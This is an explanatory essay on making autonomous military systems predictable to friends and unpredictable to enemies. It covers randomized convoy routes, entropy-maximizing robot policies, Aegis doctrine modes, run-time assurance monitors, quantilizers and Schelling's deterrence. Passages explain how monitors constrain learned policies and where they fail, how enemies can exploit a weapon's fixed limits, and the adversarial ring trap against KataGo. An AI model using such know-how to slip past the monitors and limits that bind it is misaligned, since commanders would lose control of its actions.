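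One collision does not show that zigzagging did more harm than good. The Queen Mary carried troops until 1945, and no submarine sank it. But there were other accidents and near misses of this kind. In *The "Eurymedon"* (1942), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports, two ships of one convoy collided in the English Channel when the convoy was due to turn to starboard, and the courts had to decide whether one had turned too far or the other had turned the wrong way. According to an account reprinted by the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the Australian destroyer Voyager lost its steering just after dark as it turned with the Queen Mary during a zigzag, and would have rammed the liner if its navigator had not turned it with the engines. Crews could tell from the shared pattern where each ship ought to be, so any ship that failed to follow it was especially dangerous to its neighbors.

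### Choosing a road at random

If a staff officer writes a secret timetable by habit or by looking for the best route, the enemy may be able to guess it. One remedy is to choose the timetable at random, as in the mixed strategy suggested for the route planner.

Suppose a convoy must take road A or road B, and the enemy has enough men to ambush only one. Road A runs through a gorge, so an ambush there is more destructive. The table shows how many vehicles the convoy loses.

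| | Enemy ambushes A | Enemy ambushes B |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes A | 10 | 0 |
| Convoy takes B | 0 | 5 |

If the commander always takes A, the enemy will learn this and destroy 10 vehicles each time. If he always takes B, he will lose 5 each time, so B is the best fixed choice. Now suppose he takes A with probability p. His expected loss is

enemy on A: 10p
enemy on B: 5(1 − p)

The two expected losses are equal, at 3.33 vehicles, when p = 1/3. A convoy that takes A one time in three therefore loses 3.33 vehicles on average whatever the enemy does, compared with up to 5 if it always takes B. A larger p would help an enemy who waits on A, and a smaller p would help an enemy who waits on B. If the enemy also ambushes A one time in three, he destroys 3.33 vehicles on average whichever road the convoy takes, so neither side can do better by changing only its own odds.

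Luttwak's general can use the same method to choose between his two roads. Under the losses assumed earlier, he loses 5 vehicles to breakdowns on the good road or 15 on the bad one, and 40 more if he is ambushed. He should toss a fair coin. He then expects to lose 30 vehicles whichever road the defender guards, but he would lose 45 if he always took the good road and the defender knew it.

The commander doesn't need to hide these odds. An enemy who learns that the convoy takes A one time in three still cannot do better than 3.33 vehicles on average. The commander must keep only the outcome of each draw secret. Cipher designers likewise assume that the enemy will learn the method and that only the key will remain secret.

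So the commander knows the guarantee from the start, and he can also know which road the convoy will take. A computer generates random-looking choices from a starting number, called a seed, and anyone with the seed and the program can reproduce them. If the units guarding the bridges have both, they can work out which road Thursday's convoy will take without receiving a message. The enemy can still predict only that the convoy has a two-in-three chance of taking road B.

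The guarantee is only an average, however, which may matter to a commander with a single convoy. If he always takes B, he can never lose more than 5 vehicles. If he uses the mixed strategy and the enemy waits on A, he has one chance in three of losing 10. Over 30 convoys, the mixed strategy would save about 50 vehicles compared with always taking B against an enemy who predicts it. But if he has one convoy and losing 10 vehicles would be a disaster, he might reasonably choose B.

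Police and guards have used this idea more openly than armies have. In 2007 the Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR, a program developed by Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to schedule checkpoints on the roads into the airport and patrols by bomb-detecting dogs in the terminals. It assumes that an attacker can watch the police for weeks and learn how likely they are to be at each place, then chooses the odds that make his best target as unattractive as possible. It gives more protection to places where an attack would do more damage, just as the convoy's commander avoids the gorge more often. The officers see their own schedule, so only outsiders have to guess it.

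In 2009, Tambe's group adapted the approach for US air marshals, who travel undercover on passenger flights, and in 2011 for Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston. Attacks on such targets are too rare for anyone to measure how many the schedules prevented. The schedules are easier to defend as a replacement for ones written by hand, because people who try to be random tend to avoid repeating themselves. If a staff never sends two convoys in a row through the gorge, an enemy who notices this knows which road the next convoy will take after each trip through it.

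### Random routes that still complete the mission

A robot moving through a town makes a sequence of choices while trying to finish a job. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018) showed in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* how to make its route as unpredictable as possible while keeping a guarantee about the job. DARPA and the Air Force's research laboratory paid for part of the work.

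They describe the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This is a list of the places the robot can be, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next place. The robot's policy gives the probability of choosing each action. They measure the unpredictability of a route with entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of one possible route and the sum runs over all of them. If the robot always takes the same route, H is 0. If it is equally likely to take any of eight routes, H is 3 bits, about the number of yes-or-no questions an observer would need to identify the route.

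Tossing a fair coin at every fork does not always give the highest entropy. One of their examples amounts to a fork where the right-hand road leads straight to the destination and the left-hand road leads to a second fork, from which two roads reach the destination. With a fair coin at each fork, the robot takes the right-hand road half the time, so an enemy waiting there will be right half the time. The highest-entropy policy takes the left-hand road two times in three and then tosses a fair coin at the second fork. This gives each of the three routes probability 1/3 and raises the entropy from 1.5 to 1.58 bits.

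The designer states the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express orders such as "never enter the red area" or "visit the bridge, then reach the depot and stay there", and sets the probability with which the robot must complete it. The algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, among those that meet the requirement. If the roads allow loops, there may be no such policy, because the robot could always circle once more. The designer therefore also limits the expected time.

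In three sets of simulations, Savas and colleagues found that the mission's requirements determined how much unpredictability was available:

- On a grid where the robot needed at least 14 steps on average to reach its target, a limit of 14 steps left it only the shortest routes. With 60 steps it used many different ones.
- On another grid, they gave the robot 33 steps and added places it had to visit on the way. With each addition an observer needed fewer questions to identify the route, and the number dropped sharply once the required stops forced the robot into an S-shaped path.
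- In a randomly generated environment, no policy could complete the task more than 75 percent of the time. When they accepted a lower chance of success, the routes became harder to predict. At 50 percent, an observer needed twice as many questions as he did against an older method by Tambe and others.

A commander who uses this method knows the probability that the robot will finish its task and avoid the forbidden areas, but he doesn't automatically know its route. The robot chooses at random at each fork instead of committing to a path in advance. If its designers generate those choices from a shared seed, friendly units can work them out too. But in some of the simulations, the robot sometimes slipped sideways when it tried to go forward, and the algorithm uses such slips to increase entropy. Friendly units couldn't predict the slips from the seed, so the robot would remain partly unpredictable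 to its own side.

Entropy also doesn't account for how bad each outcome is. In the game with roads A and B, the policy with the highest entropy takes each road half the time. An enemy who waits on A will then destroy 5 vehicles on average, as many as he would by waiting on B if the convoy always went that way. Taking A one time in three has a lower entropy, 0.92 bits against 1, but a much lower expected loss. Maximum entropy is a sensible goal when the commander has no idea what the enemy wants or can do. When he knows the stakes, he should choose his policy by solving a game like the one above. Savas and colleagues list a two-player version with an adversary as future work.

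Savas, Hibbard and colleagues extended the method in 2022 to systems that can observe only part of their own situation. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) concerns the entropy rate, or average unpredictability per step, which is the more useful measure for a patrol with no final destination.

### Plans that friends can read and enemies cannot

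Sharing a seed requires a message or a meeting beforehand. A system might instead act so that friends can work out its purpose by watching it, while enemies who watch the same actions cannot. A soccer player does this by feinting past an opponent while signaling to a teammate. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) treats this as a planning problem. The US Navy and Air Force were among the funders of the work.

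In the paper's example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Factories A and B hold two packages each, so there are six possible pairs. Two observers know this but don't know which pair the truck will deliver. The friendly observer has a database of barcodes that shows which factory each package came from. The hostile observer cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck loads one package at each factory, the friend can narrow the pair down to four possibilities. If it loads both packages at A, the friend knows which pair it is, while the enemy still has six possibilities.

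The formal problem has these parts:

- the truck's possible states and actions, its starting state and its true goal;
- a list of n candidate goals that both observers know;
- a sensor model for each observer, a rule that gives the signal he receives for each action and resulting state, with several actions producing the same signal;
- each observer's belief, which is the set of states consistent with every signal he has received so far.

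At the end, the enemy's belief is consistent with some number of goals, x, and the friend's with some number, c. Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by its goal difference:

GD = (x − c) / (n − 1)

A score of 1 means the friend is certain of the goal and the enemy cannot rule out any possible goal. Loading both packages at A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, and loading one at each factory scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4.

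They solved the problem in two ways. The first finds the highest-scoring plan for a given number of steps using an integer program, a standard method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. The second searches for any plan that leaves the enemy with at least k candidate goals and the friend with at most j. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, the enemy identifies the true one with probability at most 1/k, and the friend with probability at least 1/j. With k = 4 and j = 1, the friend is certain of the goal and the enemy is right at most one time in four.

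Kulkarni and colleagues tested the methods on six kinds of problem, with 30 examples of each. In one, a robot moved around a grid. The enemy could see only whether it moved vertically or horizontally. The friend could tell north or east from south or west, but not north from east or south from west. On the three simplest kinds, the integer program found better plans than the search did, but it took longer and its plans had more steps. The integer program couldn't handle the three harder kinds.

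For those, the search produced average scores of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36. Each problem had five candidate goals, so these scores mean the enemy was left with roughly one more possible goal than the friend. The search ran out of time on 7 of the 90 problems. It still did better than planning only to inform the friend or only to confuse the enemy, because a plan that clarifies the goal for one observer often clarifies it for the other.

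These gains are small, and they require the planner to know what both its friends and the enemy can see. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that if both see the same things, no plan can be clear to friends and hidden from the enemy. In the harder problems, they gave the friend the better sensors because they thought an actor would probably supply its allies with tools. An army could give its own units a receiver for coded signals, but it would lose the advantage if the enemy captured one.

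The 1/k guarantee also assumes that the enemy uses only his observations. An enemy with a copy of the planning software could run it once for each candidate goal and rule out any goal that would have produced different signals from those he observed. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, lets the robot choose its own decoy goals. If the robot chose them with a secret seed, a stolen copy of the software would probably help the enemy less.

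### Where a shared secret stops helping

A stolen key can leave its owner worse off than if he had never used one. In the two-road game, an enemy who has the seed knows the road every time. He destroys 10 vehicles on a third of the trips and 5 on the rest, or 6.67 on average. A commander who always took road B would have lost only 5. Let s be the probability that the enemy has the seed. The commander's expected loss is then

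3.33 × (1 − s) + 6.67 × s

which is below 5 only while s is less than one half.

The risk that the enemy gets the seed grows with the number of people who hold it. If each holder has a 1 percent chance of losing it to the enemy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does exceeds one half once there are 69 holders. Changing the seed every day limits the damage from each theft, but someone then has to distribute the new ones. The commander can also roll dice when the convoy is about to leave, which leaves nothing to steal beforehand, but then the guards at the bridges can't know the road in advance either.

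When only a few people know a plan, friends outside that group are no better informed than the enemy. In *The "Clan Lamont"* (1945), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports, a ship zigzagging west through the Gulf of Aden in poor visibility collided with the Karlshamn, which was sailing east. By the time the crews saw each other, they could not avoid the collision. The Admiralty had told the Karlshamn to keep north of a certain line, but it had not done so. Such an order can protect friends without revealing the secret, because the Karlshamn's crew did not need to know when the other ship would turn as long as they stayed north of the line. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a similar gap in its identification codes.

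Lost communications disrupt a shared seed less than a transmitted plan, because everyone with the seed can keep computing the same choices without contact. But coordination can fail when circumstances change. If a flood closes road A on the day the seed selects it, the convoy will take road B, while a helicopter escort that has not heard about the flood will wait over road A. The convoy and escort can agree on fallback rules beforehand, but only for changes that someone anticipated.

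A key also can't make a system predictable if its behavior is hard to work out for other reasons. The 99 drones crossing a ridge, for example, each choose a left or right gap and tend to follow the ones before them. If a random-number generator determines every drone's choice, a commander who has the seed can run the simulation before launch and see the exact split. But the seed contains no information about wind or enemy fire. If either changes the order in which the drones arrive, or stops some of them from seeing the others, the simulation may no longer match what the drones do. Wind and enemy fire also affect any other system that relies on emergent coordination.

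Learned policies can be opaque even when nothing is secret. KataGo's developers had the Go program's complete network and still did not foresee the ring trap. A secret key would not have helped them, because they already had full access to the network. They lacked the result of the long search needed to find the trap.

If the system records its seed and everything its sensors received, engineers can replay the mission step by step afterward and see where it went wrong. A commander deciding whether to launch can't use that replay to predict what the system will do, and so has to rely on tests and on operating limits that hold whatever the policy chooses.

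## Freedom of action inside limits the commander sets

A commander can also give up predicting each action and rely on knowing what a system will never do. The crew of the radar-seeking munition can program the boundaries of its search area, the radar types it may attack and the time by which it must come down. These are operating limits, which are bounds on area, time, targets or maneuvers that a system may not cross. Within them, the munition's policy can choose any path. Neither the crew nor the radar operators can predict its next turn, and there is no key for the operators to capture.

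### Orders that leave the method open

Armies have long given people this kind of freedom. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* lists seven principles of mission command: competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, matters most when the plan fails.

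Suppose a company has orders to seize a bridge so that the brigade can cross the river by dawn. If the company finds the bridge destroyed, its captain will look for a ford. His commander did not foresee the ford, but can expect him to look for another way across. An enemy who knows only about the bridge would not expect this, but one who knows the commander's intent could.

Mission command still involves control. The 2019 revision of the mission command manual brought the phrase "command and control" back into doctrine, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. The manual treats mission command as the Army's approach to command and control. This approach is hard to practice even with human subordinates. General Townsend, who then headed the Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere" because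 their superiors did not act on it.

### Commander's intent for machines

*Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025) proposes something similar for drones. When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, the drone is left with a rigid plan or none. Corbett proposes loading each drone with the "key tasks" from the commander's intent, meaning the activities a force must carry out to reach the desired result.

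In his fictional example, a ground unit has a ranked list of enemy systems to find and several areas where it expects them. The enemy jams its drones soon after launch. Each drone then falls back on its key tasks and flies to the areas in order, while its software scans the camera images for anything on the list. If it finds something, it estimates the position without GPS, using its motion sensors and a map it builds of its surroundings. It then flies back to where it lost the link, and on toward its operator, until it can transmit the position, and people decide whether to fire.

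The unit can foresee which areas the drone will visit, which objects it will look for and that it will return. Corbett concedes that no single military drone yet combines the necessary abilities, but he thinks each of them exists.

Corbett's version of intent leaves out the purpose, which is what helped the captain at the river. He chooses key tasks because they are discrete and easy to translate into instructions, and the purpose behind them is not. If the enemy has moved everything to a valley that is not on the drone's list, the drone will search the empty areas as instructed and return. A lieutenant sent on the same search might have followed the tire tracks. The drone is more predictable than the lieutenant partly because it has less of the commander's intent to work with.

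It is disputed whether software could use the purpose as well. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) states that such systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent" or weigh the moral importance of consequences. It cites two works from 2020 for this, and language models have since become good at restating what an order is for. But restating a purpose is easier than recognizing when an action no longer serves it. In a collection of articles from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jules Hurst gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian and stops because he knows from the noise and impact that something has gone wrong. A self-driving car might continue unless its developers trained it to detect that event.

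A trained subordinate also has a history with his commander. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers the seven principles a sound guide to using such weapons and puts trust at the center. He cites a survey in which soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground saw uncrewed aircraft as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed ones, though those with more experience of uncrewed aircraft were more likely to prefer them. People flew those aircraft by remote control, so the survey is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. It does suggest that soldiers will judge a weapon by its record, but a software update can make that record misleading in a way that a lieutenant's promotion does not.

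American policy so far favors limits. Deveraux (2026) explains in *A Human-Centric Framework*, an Army War College monograph, that under the Pentagon's directive, an autonomous weapon that cannot finish its mission within its set parameters may not carry on under a broader intent. It must get new guidance from a person, and if it can't, it must return to base or destroy itself.

Deveraux wants the planning staff to fill in a checklist before each use, covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. The staff would also refine the list of permitted targets for each phase of the operation. He prefers forbidding particular actions to permitting only a few easily recognized targets, such as tracked vehicles, because limiting the weapons to those targets would make them much less useful. But his approach makes it harder for a commander to foresee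 what a weapon will do, because the weapon could attack something nobody thought to forbid, which a list of permitted targets would rule out.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders authorize a weapon's future actions before deployment in an "advance control directive", modeled on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides about future treatment in case he later cannot. Commanders would first work through those actions in simulation. There they would slow down a fast system, such as an automatic defense against cyberattacks, until people could follow each decision, and speed up an undersea drone that does almost nothing for weeks. Devitt leaves open whether such systems can be predictable enough to satisfy the law, and she notes that the directive might not explain emergent behavior.

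The limits can also change during an operation. Pritchard (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art*, calls a commander's adjustable hold on AI "grip". It has two scales, one for how much the machine does without approval and one for how far it takes over roles that people normally fill. He argues that mission command needs a way to move between settings. The US Navy has had a way to do this with one weapon system for decades.

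### The captain's rules on an Aegis warship

Aegis is the combat system that links a warship's radar to its missiles and guns. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Virginia and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. The central computer, called Command and Decision, follows rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each statement sets how much the computer may do against a certain kind of threat:

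- In *manual* mode, sailors carry out every step of an engagement.
- In *Semi-Auto*, the computer works out part of the firing solution and a person decides whether to fire.
- In *Auto SM*, the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
- In *Auto-Special*, the computer fires at anything that meets the statement's parameters unless a person stops it.

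A captain can combine these, so that one statement might require a person to approve shots at aircraft while another allows automatic fire at cruise missiles, which give less warning. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior sailors drafts the statements from intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. Some are for ordinary conditions, and others are for saturation, when so many missiles are coming in that a watch of ten or twelve people could miss one. The crew checks how the statements overlap and groups them, and can then activate a group with one button.

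The crew tests the statements again on arrival, in case local air traffic would trigger them. A key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch makes this safe. Unless the key is in and turned to green, no voltage reaches the weapons, so nothing launches even if a statement is triggered. The test uses the real radar picture and the ship's real rules. Unlike this crew, Patriot crews in 2003 could not adjust their system's rules, which designers had written years earlier and which, by Scharre's account, the operators may not have fully understood.

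Scharre watched Galluch's team fight simulated targets. In manual mode they fired in under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds of the key turning green. An officer kept his hand on the key and turned it to red as soon as the missile launched, though Scharre had expected the sailors to sit back in that mode. In the last run they destroyed the simulated missile in flight.

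The captain knows in advance which kinds of target the ship will engage and how, and can prevent any launch by leaving the key at red. The enemy knows that the ship will defend itself but not which statements are active. Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with none active.

None of this protects against a captain and crew who misread the situation. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew confused the airliner with a fighter that had taken off from the same airport. The airliner was on its normal route and sending a civilian identification signal. The Navy changed its training afterward, and Galluch described learning Aegis as a thirty-year process.

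The Aegis method also depends on having someone at the key. Scharre compares a fully autonomous weapon to a ship in Auto-Special mode with the key turned to green and no one aboard. When he asked Galluch about this, Galluch had no ready answer. He then suggested simulations, live firing and a slow approach, but still expected an incident like the Vincennes in the early days.

### A monitor in place of the person with the key

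When nobody is aboard, software can do part of what the key does. In a method called run-time assurance, a simple, thoroughly checked program monitors one too complicated to check and overrides it just before it would leave a safe region.

The munition from the earlier example flies at 50 meters a second under a learned policy. Its crew wants it to stay inside a square area whatever the policy does.

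1. *The safe region.* The crew defines it in terms that the munition can measure, here the coordinates of the square.
2. *The backup controller.* This is a short handwritten routine that turns the munition away from the edge as hard as it can. If its sideways acceleration is 10 meters per second squared, the radius of the turn is 50²/10 = 250 meters. Flying straight at the edge, it therefore needs 250 meters to turn away.
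3. *The monitor.* Twice a second it works out where the munition could be at the next check. At this speed, no command from the policy can carry it more than 25 meters in that time.
4. *The switching rule.* If the munition is more than 250 + 25 = 275 meters from the edge, the policy keeps control. Otherwise the backup takes over.
5. *The return rule.* The policy gets control back once the munition is well inside, say 500 meters from the edge. Without such a gap, control would flicker between the two programs.

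The guarantee holds however well or badly the policy performs. At each check, the backup starts unless the munition will still have room to turn at the next check, so it always starts while there is room. Engineers can therefore replace the policy overnight without proving anything new about it, as long as the munition still handles the same way.

The guarantee depends on a margin that accounts for wind and position error. A tailwind of 10 meters a second raises the margin from 275 to about 365 meters. If jamming leaves the munition unsure of its position by 300 meters, the margin in still air has to be 575. In a square with sides of 4 kilometers, a 275-meter margin on every side leaves the policy about 74 percent of the area, and a 575-meter margin leaves 51 percent. If the enemy feeds the munition a false position, the monitor will keep it inside the wrong square.

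American F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014 to stop them from flying into the ground. It repeatedly computes the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a terrain map. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The complicated controller it overrides is the pilot, who has often lost consciousness or become disoriented.

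Two safety pilots on board monitored the DARPA AI agents that flew the X-62A, an F-16. The pilots never had to switch an agent off in a dogfight. But even if all 21 test flights had been dogfights, that record would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that pilots need to step in on fewer than about 13 percent of flights.

Human monitors are also slow. At the speed of the closest passes, two jets 2,000 feet apart would meet in a little over a second. Software can do some of the monitoring, as with the safety rules that the test pilot school tried on the X-62A in 2026. The Air Force's new uncrewed jets have no safety pilot, so a remote operator or a program has to do all the monitoring, and a remote operator can lose the link to the jet.

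A monitor works only for limits that are simple to check, such as limits on position, height, distance from another aircraft or the number of missiles fired. A monitor that enforced "Do not attack civilians" would have to recognize civilians, which would make it as complicated and as hard to verify as the policy it was monitoring. Commanders usually substitute something measurable, such as an area that they believe has no civilians in it. The limit then protects civilians only if that belief is true, and the belief can go out of date while the munition is in the air.

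### What a forbidden road costs

Limits sometimes rule out an optimizer's best option. The convoy's choice between two roads shows how to measure the effect. An ambush would destroy 10 vehicles on road A or 5 on road B, and the best mixed strategy held the expected loss to 3.33 vehicles.

Now add road C, which runs through a town. Houses shelter the convoy, so an ambush there costs only 2 vehicles. The best strategy again makes every ambush equally costly:

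10a = 5b = 2c, with a + b + c = 1

The solution is a = 0.125, b = 0.25 and c = 0.625, and the convoy then loses an average of 1.25 vehicles per ambush. An unrestricted planner would send the convoy through the town 62.5 percent of the time, because the table includes vehicle losses but not harm to the people who live there.

If the commander forbids road C, the game goes back to two roads and a loss of 3.33 vehicles per convoy. That is 2.08 more than if he allowed road C, or about 62 more over 30 convoys. But he knows for certain that no convoy will enter the town, and the enemy still has to guess between A and B.

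The commander could also cap the use of C instead of banning it. If convoys take C a fraction c of the time, and split the rest between A and B as before, the loss is 3.33 × (1 − c) for any c up to 0.625. Each tenth of the traffic he allows through the town saves a third of a vehicle. Because the saving is proportional, a little traffic doesn't bring most of the benefit, and he has no reason in these figures to compromise. Where the law protects the town, the extra losses don't justify breaking the rule, but a staff that has calculated them knows how many more escorts to request.

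### When the enemy knows the limits

One objection is that the enemy will find out what the system may not do and exploit those limits. A radar crew that knows the munition's square can park 200 meters outside it, or stay silent until the time when it knows the munition must land. The backup controller adds to the problem because it always turns the same way near the edge, so the enemy can place a gun there. Limits are vulnerable to behavioral hacking because their whole value to the commander is that they never change with circumstances.

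An enemy can abuse in the same way the rule that a weapon must go home if it can neither finish its mission nor get guidance. If he moves his radars out of the square and jams the link, he defeats the munition without firing at it. Deveraux acknowledges that the rule burdens units with poor communications. Corbett's drones avoid that problem, but each one flies back toward its operator, so an enemy who plots several returns could find the operators where the lines meet.

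One reply is to keep the limits secret, which helps a lot at first in the three-road game. An enemy who thinks all three roads are open will do best by ambushing A 12.5 percent of the time, B 25 percent and C 62.5 percent. Against those ambushes a convoy loses 1.25 vehicles on average whichever road it takes, so secretly forbidding C does not increase the average loss.

But the enemy can infer the secret from the routes the convoys take. If C were open, a convoy would avoid it on any one trip with probability 0.375, and on four trips in a row only about 2 percent of the time. After four such trips, a watchful enemy has probably withdrawn from the town, and the loss rises toward 2.08 vehicles a trip. Secrecy therefore works much better for a single raid than for a long campaign.

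A commander can vary some limits instead. The crew might redraw the munition's square each night, or randomly choose the hour when it comes down, so that the enemy can't use last night's safe parking place to find a safe one tonight. The friendly ship offshore then needs the new edges every night, and they have to be sent to it secretly. The variations must also stay within any line that the commander must never cross, so he can shrink the square away from the airport but can't include the airport even occasionally.

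Publicizing the limits that protect civilians has advantages that partly make up for the enemy's exploitation of them. Residents and neighboring units can rely on a rule they know, as ships in the Gulf of Aden could have relied on the Admiralty's dividing line if the Karlshamn had kept to it. Enemies can exploit soldiers' restraint in the same way, and armies have generally accepted this. The enemy's gain is also limited, because he learns some things the system will not do but still has to guess which of the remaining actions it will take. An opponent who worked out the ring trap against KataGo gained far more, because he could steer the program into a loss.

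The more serious weakness of limits is that a commander can't forbid a maneuver nobody has imagined, and open-ended optimization is good at finding such maneuvers.

### Choosing at random among the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addressed this weakness in a 2016 paper on what she called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the problem as an optimizer ignoring whatever its goal leaves out. For example, a program told to make money on the stock market would not take into account whether it causes a crash. The military application below is an extrapolation from Taylor's result, since she was not writing about war.

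A quantilizer picks a good action that its owners might have picked anyway, rather than the best one. It needs a score for each action, a fraction q, and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some familiar and tolerable way of choosing, such as a trained staff's planning. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as one that ranks the actions by score, keeps the top q of the base distribution, and draws an action at random from those. With q = 0.1, it draws from the highest-scoring tenth of what the staff might have done. With q = 1, it chooses as the staff would, and as q shrinks toward 0, it approaches an ordinary optimizer.

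The safety guarantee takes two lines to derive. The quantilizer chooses any action a with probability Q(a), which is D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction and 0 otherwise. (An action on the borderline falls in between.) So

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a

Let c(a) be a hidden cost of the action, zero or more, which the score does not measure. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

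expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the staff's plans would cut off a hospital's only supply road, and that the score doesn't count harm to hospitals. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most 1 time in 100, while an optimizer might choose one every time if cutting the road scores best. The quantilizer's limit holds even if the commander never thought of the hospital, so it covers cases that a list of forbidden actions would miss. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy gave some action a higher probability than the quantilizer's limit allows, an adversary could put all of the hidden cost on that action.

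A quantilizer is also harder for the enemy to predict. If the staff has 100 equally likely plans, the quantilizer draws from ten of them. An enemy with a copy of the software can then predict its choice only one time in ten, whereas he could predict an optimizer's choice every time.

A quantilizer would be less able to surprise the enemy. Falco won its simulated dogfights with head-on gun attacks. If 1 in 10,000 of American pilots' recorded maneuvers were such an attack, a quantilizer based on those maneuvers with q = 0.05 would choose it at most once in 500 maneuvers. Such an agent would seldom have risked flying through debris, but it probably would not have won 5–0.

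The bound also weakens if the system quantilizes too often. Quantilizing each of ten successive decisions with q = 0.1 raises the limit for the whole sequence to (1/q)¹⁰, or 10 billion, times its base probability, which guarantees nothing. To avoid this, the system has to rank and draw complete plans, but a plan for a long operation is hard to score in advance.

The ceiling of 1/q is a worst case. Hidden costs that arise by accident may have little to do with the ranking, in which case the quantilizer's costs stay close to the staff's. An enemy, however, can make the worst case happen. Suppose he can prepare against ten of the 100 plans, and a prepared defense destroys 10 vehicles. If he can't rank the plans, the convoy loses 1 vehicle on average. If he can rank them, he prepares against the ten the quantilizer draws from, and the convoy loses 10 every time. A staff choosing among all 100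 would still lose 1 on average. Raising q to 0.5 would reduce the quantilizer's average loss to 2, but it would also mean accepting more mediocre plans.

The commander has to estimate the base cost from past operations, so he may not notice the change in time. Once the enemy prepares differently, the true base cost may be much higher than his estimate, and he could then lose more than the bound calculated from that estimate.

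## When the enemy's uncertainty makes a crisis more dangerous

The radar crew in the earlier examples is already at war with the side that launched the munition, so anything the crew fails to foresee helps that side. But before a war, a government that wants to prevent an attack needs its rival to foresee the consequences of attacking. The rival also has to be confident that nobody will attack it if it holds back.

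The US Department of Defense's *Summary of the National Defense Strategy* (2018) calls for American forces to be "strategically predictable, but operationally unpredictable". Strength and joint action with allies are supposed to leave no doubt that the United States will resist aggression, while the movements and positions of its forces keep enemy decision-makers unsure. For example, a rival should be certain that an attack on an American ally would bring a carrier group into the war, but should not know where the carriers will be on a given day.

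With an autonomous weapon, tactics are harder to separate from the response to provocation, because one policy produces both. Suppose a munition that attacks radars patrols offshore during a tense week in which nobody has fired. Its owner loses nothing if the enemy's radar crew knows that switching on a radar for a routine check will not trigger an attack. If the owner publishes the whole policy, the crew would also learn how to evade the munition in wartime, but if he publishes nothing, the crew could start a war by testing its equipment.

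### A risk that neither side fully controls

Some uncertainty may still help to prevent a war. The American economist Thomas Schelling makes the classic argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). If a government threatens all-out war over a small advance, its rival may doubt that it would destroy itself over so little. Schelling proposes that the government instead threaten a *risk* of war that it does not entirely control, so that the rival can't count on the government to hold back at the last moment.

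He imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on a certain number. The owner tells the Russians the odds and proves to them that he cannot stop the box until they meet his demands. If the risk is 1 percent a week, the chance of war within n weeks is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10 percent after ten weeks and 41 percent after a year. The owner might bring himself to accept the first week's risk, and the Russians have a reason to comply early.

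A government doesn't create this pressure by announcing that it might choose to retaliate, because Schelling expects the enemy to guess that the government would rather not. He therefore sees a point in keeping the enemy uncertain about events that are partly beyond anyone's control, but not about the government's own motives.

An autonomous weapon that its own commanders cannot predict seems well suited to threatening an enemy with a risk that nobody fully controls. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find threats more credible when a machine would carry them out. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. Each respondent read one of three threats, chosen at random: an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat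 that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated launch system would carry out.

Respondents found both explicit threats more credible than the ambiguous one and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples also gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call it somewhat inconsistent. The public, unlike the members of Parliament, thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. The researchers had told respondents that the automated system existed and what would set it off, but a real enemy may know neither.

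Schelling requires exact odds only in his imaginary example. He compares the brink of war to a curved, uneven slope. Neither the climber nor the onlookers can be sure how great the risk of slipping is, but they can all see the slope. If the enemy does not realize that a patrol is autonomous, or assumes that its software is reliable, he feels no pressure, but an accident is just as likely.

The risk must also depend on what the enemy does. Let r₁ be the chance of war if he advances, r₀ the chance if he holds back, L his loss in a war and G his gain from advancing. Roughly, he will hold back if

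(r₁ − r₀) × L > G

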